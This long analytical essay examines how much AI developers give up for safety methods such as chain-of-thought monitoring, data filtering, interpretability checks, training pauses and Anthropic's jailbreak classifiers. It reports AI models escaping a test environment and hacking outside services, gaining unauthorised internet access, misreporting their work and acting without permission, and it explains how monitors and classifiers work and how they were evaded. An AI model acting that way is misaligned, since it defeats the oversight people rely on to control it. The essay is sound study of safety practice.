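Guaranteed-safe AI aims to replace testing with proof. Researchers would specify which outcomes are unacceptable, build a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, and prove that its actions stay below a chosen level of risk. Testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that there is none, and a system that recognised the tests could behave well until they were over. A proof could cover situations that testers had not thought of, but only if the model of the world was accurate.

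Delaney and colleagues explained that nobody can yet prove a large language model safe, because the proof would need a detailed account of how the system reasons, which nobody has. Some of their reviewers considered the whole topic particularly ambitious. The alignment tax of this approach is unknown because no one has a guaranteed-safe system to compare with an ordinary one of similar ability. It is reasonable to expect such systems to be less capable at first, but no measurements support this.

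Public money, including £59 million from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, supports much of the work on guaranteed-safe AI. Arb Research guesses that between 10 and 100 people work on it, the same range it gives for chain-of-thought monitoring, which all the leading companies fund. Some researchers are pursuing narrower tools that could work with existing models. In one plan, a "gatekeeper" sits between a possibly dangerous system and its users and lets through only actions that it can prove safe. Researchers have also built a benchmark for AI systems that write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. Developers could adopt tools like these without abandoning deep learning, so they are more likely to be used than a fully guaranteed system.

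### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things by removing material, such as detailed biology relevant to weapons, from the text on which they pretrain it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, and anyone who can download the model can remove its refusals with a little further training. Filtering should be harder to undo, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material, so it is especially attractive for open-weight models.

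In 2024 Delaney and colleagues doubted that filtering pretraining data would work well. A model might infer the missing information from clues in the remaining text, and removing too much could damage its general ability. They preferred unlearning, which deletes knowledge after training, and cited a result from Li and colleagues, who had reduced a model's performance on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost to the level of guessing, with minimal losses on ordinary benchmarks. That result was for unlearning, and filtering may not keep the losses as small. With filtering, a developer also has to choose what to remove before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, and correcting a mistake means pretraining again, whereas it can try unlearning on a finished model and discard the result.

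Opinion has since become more favourable. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, and Anthropic published its own study of filtering the same year. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on the method, funded by Anthropic and academic institutions, and lists a pretraining safety team at OpenAI. These are signs of serious interest, but we cannot infer from a published study whether a company filtered the data for the models it sells.

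The developers with the most to gain from filtering may be the least inclined to do it. Arb Research observes that Chinese companies mostly publish their models' weights, often make little attempt at safety, and keep their training data closed. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the companies filter it. If they don't, unwillingness to spend money on filtering is a more natural explanation than high cost.

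### Interpretability checks before release

An interpretability check would examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception or dangerous goals before the developer releases it. Such a check might reveal these signs even in a model that has learned to behave well in tests. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to a single concept. Using similar methods, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features for unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking in a medium-sized model in 2024, and changed the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. They acknowledged that this showed only that the approach might plausibly become useful for safety.

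The check does not alter the model, so it does not reduce the model's performance. It does take researchers' time and computation, and it causes delay. The burden is larger if the check finds a problem, because the developer must then retrain the model, restrict it, or release it with a known fault. A company might therefore welcome a check that has never found a serious problem and like it much less once it finds one.

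DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders is the clearest case of a method losing support because of test results. In 2025 its interpretability team reported negative results for them on practical tasks and made further work on them a lower priority. Other researchers found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use those features to identify the model's concepts. DeepMind kept working on interpretability, and Neel Nanda and his colleagues there argued for a "pragmatic" version that applies simple tools to specific safety problems and judges them by the results. Anthropic continued trying to trace how a model's internal parts work together and published tools for others to use. The two companies set different priorities even though both could see the same published evidence.

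There is also disagreement about whether such checks reduce risk enough. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reports that reviewers questioned both interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". It advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. In terms of the adoption rule, this doubt concerns a method's safety value, not its cost. The doubt is fair if a developer has no plan for failed checks, but detection can prevent harm when the developer is willing to hold a model back.

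### Why a method goes unused

Cost is only one of several possible reasons developers don't use a method, and for most of these four methods it isn't the best-supported reason. Debate and formal proofs are immature, and one widely used interpretability tool did badly in tests. Filtering is the most likely of the four to be a method that works but that some developers don't use because of its cost, though the public evidence doesn't show which developers these are.

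Organisations with no product to protect can help show whether a method goes unused because it is immature or because it is costly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of agent foundations, moved away from it because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The institute had no customers to lose, so an alignment tax can't have been the reason. If charities, universities and governments were successfully using a method on their own models while companies ignored it, cost to the product would be a much better explanation than immaturity. Immaturity and cost can be connected, though. A method may remain immature because companies with the computing power to develop it expect no return, and a shortage of large models outside those companies could hold back a method that would work if someone paid to try it.

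Developers may also leave a method unused because they do not need it yet. Delaney and colleagues thought this was one reason companies had little incentive to study power-seeking, along with the possible loss of usefulness. The models of 2024 could do little harm by seeking power, and Delaney and colleagues expected interest to rise if models became more capable and began to do so. *Whose Safety?* found a similar shift across the field, with work on attacks, defences and related subjects rising from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, after chatbots spread. If developers adopt a method soon after the failure it addresses appears in their own models, while its cost stays the same, lack of need probably explains why they had not used it earlier. The growth of control research fits this explanation, but outsiders were demonstrating the method during the same period, and it is hard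 to separate the two influences.

A company may sensibly choose not to use a safety method it does not need yet, but someone may still need to work on that method now. A method aimed at a failure that appears suddenly has to be ready beforehand, because a developer that waits for the failure may not have time to develop it.

Some methods that seem unused may be in use but kept secret. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research especially likely to go unpublished, since describing a defence helps people attack it. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide safety work that makes their models more capable. If they do hide it, published research will contain too few methods with a negative tax, whereas critics think the adopted set contains too many low-tax methods. This would make it harder to interpret a comparison between published and adopted methods.

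Asking companies directly can reduce this uncertainty, but only to the extent that they answer truthfully. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey that included questions about their safety practices, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The other four may have little to report or may prefer not to say. Outside auditors with access to training records could verify what a survey can't, such as whether a company filtered its data.

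Cost remains the right explanation when a developer knows that a method works and still leaves it out. The best evidence for that would be a measurement of the method's cost together with a record of the developer's decision. Without those, one could look for cases where the cost falls while the method's effectiveness and the developer's priorities stay the same, since a developer that had objected only to the cost should then adopt the method. Another test is whether a company uses the method in its internal models. These have no outside customers who might leave for a rival, so a method that the company rejected for its effect on sales should appear there first. If it is missing there too, either the company doubts that it works or the cost that matters is something other than lost customers, such as its researchers' time.

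## Whether developers pay for safety that costs them performance, time or revenue

On the strictest version of the biased-sample view, AI developers never keep a safety measure that makes their product worse or more expensive, or delays its release. One clear exception would refute this version. A weaker version allows for small sacrifices, and for larger ones when an accident leaves a developer little choice. To test the weaker version, we need to know how much the developer gave up and what else it gained by doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time or computation for safety in 2026, and OpenAI published a good deal about its reasons.

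### The monitorability tax

A second model, the monitor, can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. The monitorability tax is the performance or computation a developer gives up to keep the chain of thought useful to the monitor.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task, and measures it with 13 evaluations. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's answer changed. Others set problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. The score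 is roughly the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that detects 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned at greater length were also easier to monitor. To find out how a model's size affects monitoring, the researchers trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. They gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that did equally well on standard tests.

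A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computation in total. A larger model does more computation for each token (a short piece of text) it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without putting it into words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model uses 4 units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, using 4,000 units. A small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 10,000 tokens, using 10,000 units. The monitorability tax is then 150%, by the conversion Leike proposed for the alignment tax. With 10,000 units, the large model could have generated 2,500 tokens. If that raised its success rate from 70% to 72%, the tax at equal computation would be two percentage points. OpenAI uses the term for both the extra computation and the lost capability, and describes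 the lost capability as small.

The researchers trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't follow the trend, perhaps by chance. Their capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax might differ on other work. They also ignored the extra time that long reasoning takes, which would matter to a customer waiting for an answer.

The researchers also tested asking a model a follow-up question about its behaviour after it has answered, and having the monitor read the new reasoning too. This made models easier to monitor, especially those that had reasoned only briefly. It also takes less computation, because the developer asks the question only when someone wants a closer look, not on every request. The researchers called these results preliminary.

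### What OpenAI has paid to keep reasoning readable

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might have to accept such a tax as models improved and did riskier work. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model until then, and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had made such a fall easier for outsiders to notice in April 2026, when Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), promised monitorability results for future reasoning models and published many of the tests for other developers to use.

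In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave several reasons why the company could rely less on monitoring the chain of thought. Models increasingly work with people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from supervision. Better pretraining has also made models much smarter even when they do not reason in words. Both changes make the models more useful to customers, so undoing them would make the models less capable. OpenAI released the more capable model and accepted that its reasoning would be harder to monitor.

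It had an argument for doing so, because its own tests showed Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. A developer might reasonably accept less readable reasoning from a model that misbehaves less often, although readable reasoning is one way to check whether the improvement is real.

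OpenAI keeps some rules that protect the chain of thought. Pachocki wrote that the company rewards the results of a model's reasoning but tries not to supervise the reasoning itself. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked good, the text would become less informative. For the same reason, OpenAI hid the chain of thought from customers when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Hiding it also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on the reasoning. Pachocki called that a secondary motive, but a company with no interest in safety might have hidden the reasoning for that motive alone.

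Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the company loses by following its rule against grading the reasoning. It gives up any improvement the grading would have brought but saves the work of doing it. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It kept the rule after its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, a finding Redwood Research mostly agreed with after reviewing the evidence.

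The design of the model itself involves a larger trade-off. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a looped Transformer in part of Astra. This design passes information through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, so some of the reasoning never appears as text. According to studies that Kahn cites, it can match the performance of a standard model with 50% to 90% less computation.

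If those savings held for the largest models, a looped model would need 10 to 50 units of computation for work that takes a standard model 100. A developer that kept its model's reasoning in words would then use 2 to 10 times as much computation as a competitor that did not, a tax of 100% to 900%. The tax can therefore rise when the alternative becomes more efficient, even if the safety method does not change.

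OpenAI said that it had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If so, it gave up some of the possible savings, although it has not said how much. Critics worried more about competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Kahn adds that many business customers were complaining about the price of the best models, which makes the temptation to go further stronger.

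OpenAI's clearest sacrifice for safety is the computation it uses for monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of training, testing and other research use takes about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. If a developer monitored half of its use this way, monitoring would take 10% as much computation as running all its models, the level that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The estimate covers internal work, where OpenAI doesn't risk losing customers. But when OpenAI released Astra, it also began monitoring all customer use of the model that involves tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost".

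### Pauses in training

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July, describes failures that appeared when a few employees used a new model designed for long tasks. OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered these failures. The company paused access to the model, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

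A much more serious failure happened the same month. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

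On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

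The next pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. During it, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

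Some of the cost continued after training resumed. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. It acknowledged that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

### Limits on Astra and a shelved successor

OpenAI slowed Astra itself for a different reason. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023, lists dangerous capabilities and the protections that each requires. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might reach this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*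 (2026) reported that the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards that the framework required. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

OpenAI released Astra with restrictions on 3 September, 27 days after that announcement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop other customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

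These restrictions made the product worse for some paying customers, which contradicts a strict version of the biased-sample view. They also protected OpenAI, since a major attack carried out with Astra could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of trust. OpenAI planned to widen access and reduce the interruptions, so these drawbacks should shrink over time.

OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

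OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back the finished model, since a model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The decision still looks costly, because in thezvi's view Anthropic had the lead at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also kept most of what it had built, since it hoped to train later models from the same base model. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model to use. The decision shows that OpenAI will discard a release that fails its alignment tests, but these tests covered behavior that customers would care about too.

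### Anthropic's pauses and its abandoned pledge

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The Anadolu Agency had reported a month earlier that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but it also followed an accident.

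Six months before these events, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company had made that pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

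A serious argument for this condition, similar to the EA Forum essay's point about burdensome safeguards, is that a careful developer that stops may leave the lead to less careful ones. But every developer in a close race can use this argument, and if all of them do, nobody pauses however dangerous the systems become. The condition also releases Anthropic from its pledge when competitive pressure to cut corners is strongest.

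Under the adoption rule, the condition makes the decision to pause depend on what the pause would cost. Suppose a pause would cost 3 if competitors were a year behind and 12 if they were level, and the developer would give up as much as 5 for the added safety. The developer pauses in the first case and continues in the second, although the danger and the amount it would give up are the same in both. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually held first place for only a few months in 2025, so a developer would seldom have a large enough lead.

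The change is the best evidence here for the biased-sample view, because a company known for its concern about safety removed a burdensome commitment partly to keep up. The publication Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". That was too strong, because both companies paused some work within six months. Axios pointed out that neither stopped completely, however, and Anthropic's pauses were short and covered only part of its work. The old pledge could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate.

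### Advance commitments and accidents

It matters whether a developer accepted a cost before or after an accident, because an accident makes safety measures more attractive even to a company that cares only about money. Suppose a company has had a breach and a two-week pause would cost it 10. Without the pause, there is a 10% chance of another breach, which would cost 200 in lost customers, legal claims and new regulation. The pause avoids an expected loss of 20, for a net gain of 10. If the company had estimated the chance at 1% before the accident, the expected loss would have been only 2 and it would not have paused.

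| Cost | Origin | Did it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule against grading the reasoning | Chosen in advance | Yes, in each training run |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in August | Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | No, though stricter controls remained |
| OpenAI's slowdown and limits on Astra | Chosen in advance, in a policy from 2023 | Limits remained at launch |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | Mostly the same events as the August pause | Yes, in research and for customers |
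| OpenAI's pause in September | A model's unauthorised internet access | No, but training stayed offline |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests | One release only |
| Anthropic's pauses | Followed breaches during its tests | Training environments paused for several weeks |

The slowdown of Astra is the strongest counterexample to the biased-sample view, because OpenAI wrote the rule years before it knew which model would trigger it. But the rule came into force weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI would have struggled to explain why it was ignoring its own policy. Anthropic's abandoned pledge shows that a company can also rewrite a commitment before it becomes burdensome. A written rule is therefore better evidence that a developer will accept losses for safety once the developer has followed it at a real loss.

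OpenAI's November account describes slower releases as a continuing result of its requirements. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry agreed on shared safety standards. He also wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce those standards, which suggests he did not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

Nobody has published the total cost, but it was probably small compared with OpenAI's revenue, which the Business Times reported in August 2026 was running at more than $40 billion a year. If Astra would have added 10% to that revenue and the safety work delayed it by a month, the delay would have cost about $330 million, or 0.8% of a year's revenue. If the delay had also driven away customers who brought in 3% of revenue, and they had stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost another $1.2 billion. These assumptions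 are guesses, and they leave out the delay to research, which OpenAI considered significant. They suggest that the loss depends mostly on whether customers come back.

Competitors can reduce such losses by slowing down together. Axios reported that all the leading companies had signed a letter on "pacing" the development of AI. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic should respond by holding back its next large models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. If companies matched each other's restraint, each would lose fewer customers by pausing, and the same willingness to accept losses would lead to more safety.

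Most of the evidence about this spending comes from OpenAI itself, and the spending does not guarantee that the safeguards work. In October, Redwood Research and the safety evaluator METR reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

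In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreement is still a concession, because OpenAI voluntarily accepted the risk of unfavourable findings.

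These cases show that developers sometimes adopt safety measures that require sacrifices. OpenAI accepted a delay, restrictions on a product, and monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computation as the activity it monitors. When a developer adopts a method despite such sacrifices, that is better evidence that the method reduces serious risk than the adoption of a profitable method would be.

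The evidence still supports the weaker claim that losses in performance, time or revenue strongly influence which safety methods developers adopt. Developers mostly accepted such losses to prevent failures that had already happened, that their own tests had found, or that could have damaged them directly. OpenAI released the more capable model when safety would have required a less capable one, as with the monitorability tax. Anthropic withdrew its promise when keeping it might have meant stopping while competitors continued. None of this evidence shows a developer giving up a large part of its performance or revenue to prevent a harm that neither it nor its customers had yet encountered.

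## Whether costly safety methods become cheap

Developers seldom give up much performance or revenue for safety, so a costly method's best chance of adoption may be research that lowers its cost. Many unused methods might simply be ones whose cost nobody has reduced yet. RLHF is weak evidence that such research leads to adoption, because the performance losses that early researchers measured were mostly modest and partly disappeared as models grew. Anthropic's misuse classifiers are a better test, because the company published their cost before and after the research that reduced it, and its researchers named that cost as an obstacle to using them.

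### Anthropic's first misuse classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers that guard a model against jailbreaks, one checking the user's requests and the other checking the model's answers. Anthropic wrote rules about acceptable content that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. It then trained the classifiers on many example requests and answers that its model Claude wrote using these rules. The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical or biological weapons.

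In a two-month trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used so much computation that Anthropic thought it might not be practical to deploy. The company then built a version that used less computation and cut the success rate of jailbreaks on 10,000 test prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. One participant in a week-long public demonstration found a universal jailbreak.

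The extra computation was still more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the computation and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The whole team, including Leike, worked at Anthropic, so this is unusually direct evidence that cost held a developer back from using a method it knew to work. However, "limited" is weaker than "prevented", and the same paper gives refusal rates on production traffic for a version of the 2025 system, so Anthropic seems to have run it on customers' requests in some form.

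### How the 2026 design saves computation

The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, and attackers had exploited this. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced its two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt, but it used 50% more computation than the 2025 system.

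The researchers then divided the work between a cheap check and an expensive one. Every exchange goes through the cheap check, and only the suspicious ones go on to a larger classifier. Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the larger classifier, and p the share of exchanges that go on to it. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + p × c₂

The cheap check can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to a second look.

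The first two-stage version ran a small classifier on every exchange, using about a third as much compute as the larger classifier, and passed about 10% of exchanges on to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from it.

The researchers replaced the small classifier with a linear probe in the final version. As the guarded model writes, it computes thousands of numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. In training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the numbers. For an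 open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a weighted combination of their scores decides the outcome. With c₁ close to zero, the average cost is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving in the paper.

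The table gives the paper's results for each design, with the 2025 design's computation set at 100. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Computation | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
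| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four designs (150 divided by 3.5 is about 43). The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the 2025 design. A newer model for the larger classifier and better engineering account for a factor of roughly three, and the two-stage arrangement and the probe account for the rest.

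Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the added computation at about 1%. The two accounts are consistent, because if the 2025 design added 23.7%, a system that uses 3.5% as much computation as that design adds about 0.8%. Dividing 23.7% by 40 gives 0.6%, which is too low because the 40-fold figure uses a different baseline. The 1% figure assumes that the classifiers guard Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a smaller model, about 5% if that model needed only a fifth as much computation as Opus 4.0.

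### Refusals and protection

The refusal figures are harder to compare. Anthropic calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. The 0.38% is the difference in refusal rate between a guarded and an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which amounts to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the new system flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Compared with the paper's production figure for the 2025 design, 0.073%, the drop is only about 32%. Both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one, although these figures come from different periods and models.

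The research clearly reduced computation, but it may have changed refusals much less. When the researchers tested the probe alone, it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If the final system does the same, part of the remaining burden falls on scientists, and an average over all users would hide it.

Saving computation does not seem to have weakened the protection. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. These counts are too small to rank the designs reliably. At the 2025 design's rate, that many attempts would have found between three and four serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards and some of the test questions also changed between trials. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the first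 two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Even so, the classifiers come closer than RLHF to the clearest kind of evidence that research makes safety affordable. A developer considered the method's cost an obstacle, specific research results lowered that cost, and the method seems to protect at least as well as before. The remaining doubt is about adoption. Cunningham and colleagues write that the final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they measured its refusals in a shadow deployment, where a system usually scores real requests without acting on them.

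Anthropic adds that the probe builds on its interpretability research. Interpretability checks before release are still rare, but work in the same field helped make another safety method about eight times cheaper. An outsider who judged alignment research by the methods in use would credit the classifiers and might overlook the contribution of interpretability research.

### Concentrating the tax on a few tasks

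The classifiers are cheap because the larger one runs on few exchanges, and much more expensive safeguards can be limited in the same way. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen proposed reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. A safeguard that makes 1% of tasks cost 10 times as much adds 9% to the total cost, and one that makes them cost 100 times as much adds 99%.

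The added cost therefore depends heavily on the size of the dangerous share. Gooen's estimate that a treatment costing a hundred times as much would add about 10% assumed a share of 0.1%. At 5.5%, the share that Anthropic's probe passes on, the same treatment would add about 545%.

The weak point is identifying the right tasks. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 tasks are dangerous, and that a detector picks out 90% of the dangerous tasks and 1% of the harmless ones. The developer then treats 90 dangerous tasks and 999 harmless ones. If treatment makes a task cost 100 times as much, total costs rise by 108%, and most of the extra money goes to harmless tasks. The detector also misses ten dangerous tasks, so even a perfect treatment would leave a tenth of the danger if all the dangerous tasks are equally dangerous. A more sensitive detector would catch more of them but would also pick out more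 harmless tasks.

Gooen suggested two ways to find the critical tasks. One is to judge their importance in advance. Developing and deploying frontier models is an obvious candidate, and a large company's database migration matters more than a small local one. The other is to arrange the work so that little of it is dangerous, as companies do when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and have everyone else send requests.

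Restricting access looks more reliable than predicting danger, because an agent without access to an account cannot empty it. But the developer still has to know which kinds of access matter. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a developer that saved its best safeguards for deployed products would have missed the attack. Choosing where to apply safeguards should be easiest when the danger is recognisable, as with questions about weapons, and hardest when an AI system has a reason to make a dangerous task look ordinary.

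### Safety training that damages reasoning

Researchers can redesign a misuse classifier without touching the model it guards. Safety training changes the model itself and can damage its other abilities, so its drawbacks are harder to remove. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in reasoning models. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary chatbot model on worked solutions to problems. They then trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

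They compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while the reasoning in SafeChain is long. The table gives the model's average accuracy on two mathematics tests and an advanced science test, and the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
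| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left the model almost twice as harmful as it had been before reasoning training. On eight GPUs, the safety training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, so in Leike's terms the development tax was tiny, but the performance tax was very large.

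Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models derived from the same chatbot model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's science score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. With SafeChain, the other model, LIMO, lost 8 points and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

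"Safety Tax" concludes that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but its evidence is too weak to support that. It tested one training recipe, which included no ordinary reasoning problems that might have helped the models keep their skills, and one of its three accuracy tests has only 30 problems. The SafeChain paper had also reported that training on its dataset could improve some reasoning scores. The "Safety Tax" experiment shows that a crude form of safety training can greatly reduce reasoning accuracy, but a developer that took more care might lose much less.

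### Attempts to remove the safety tax

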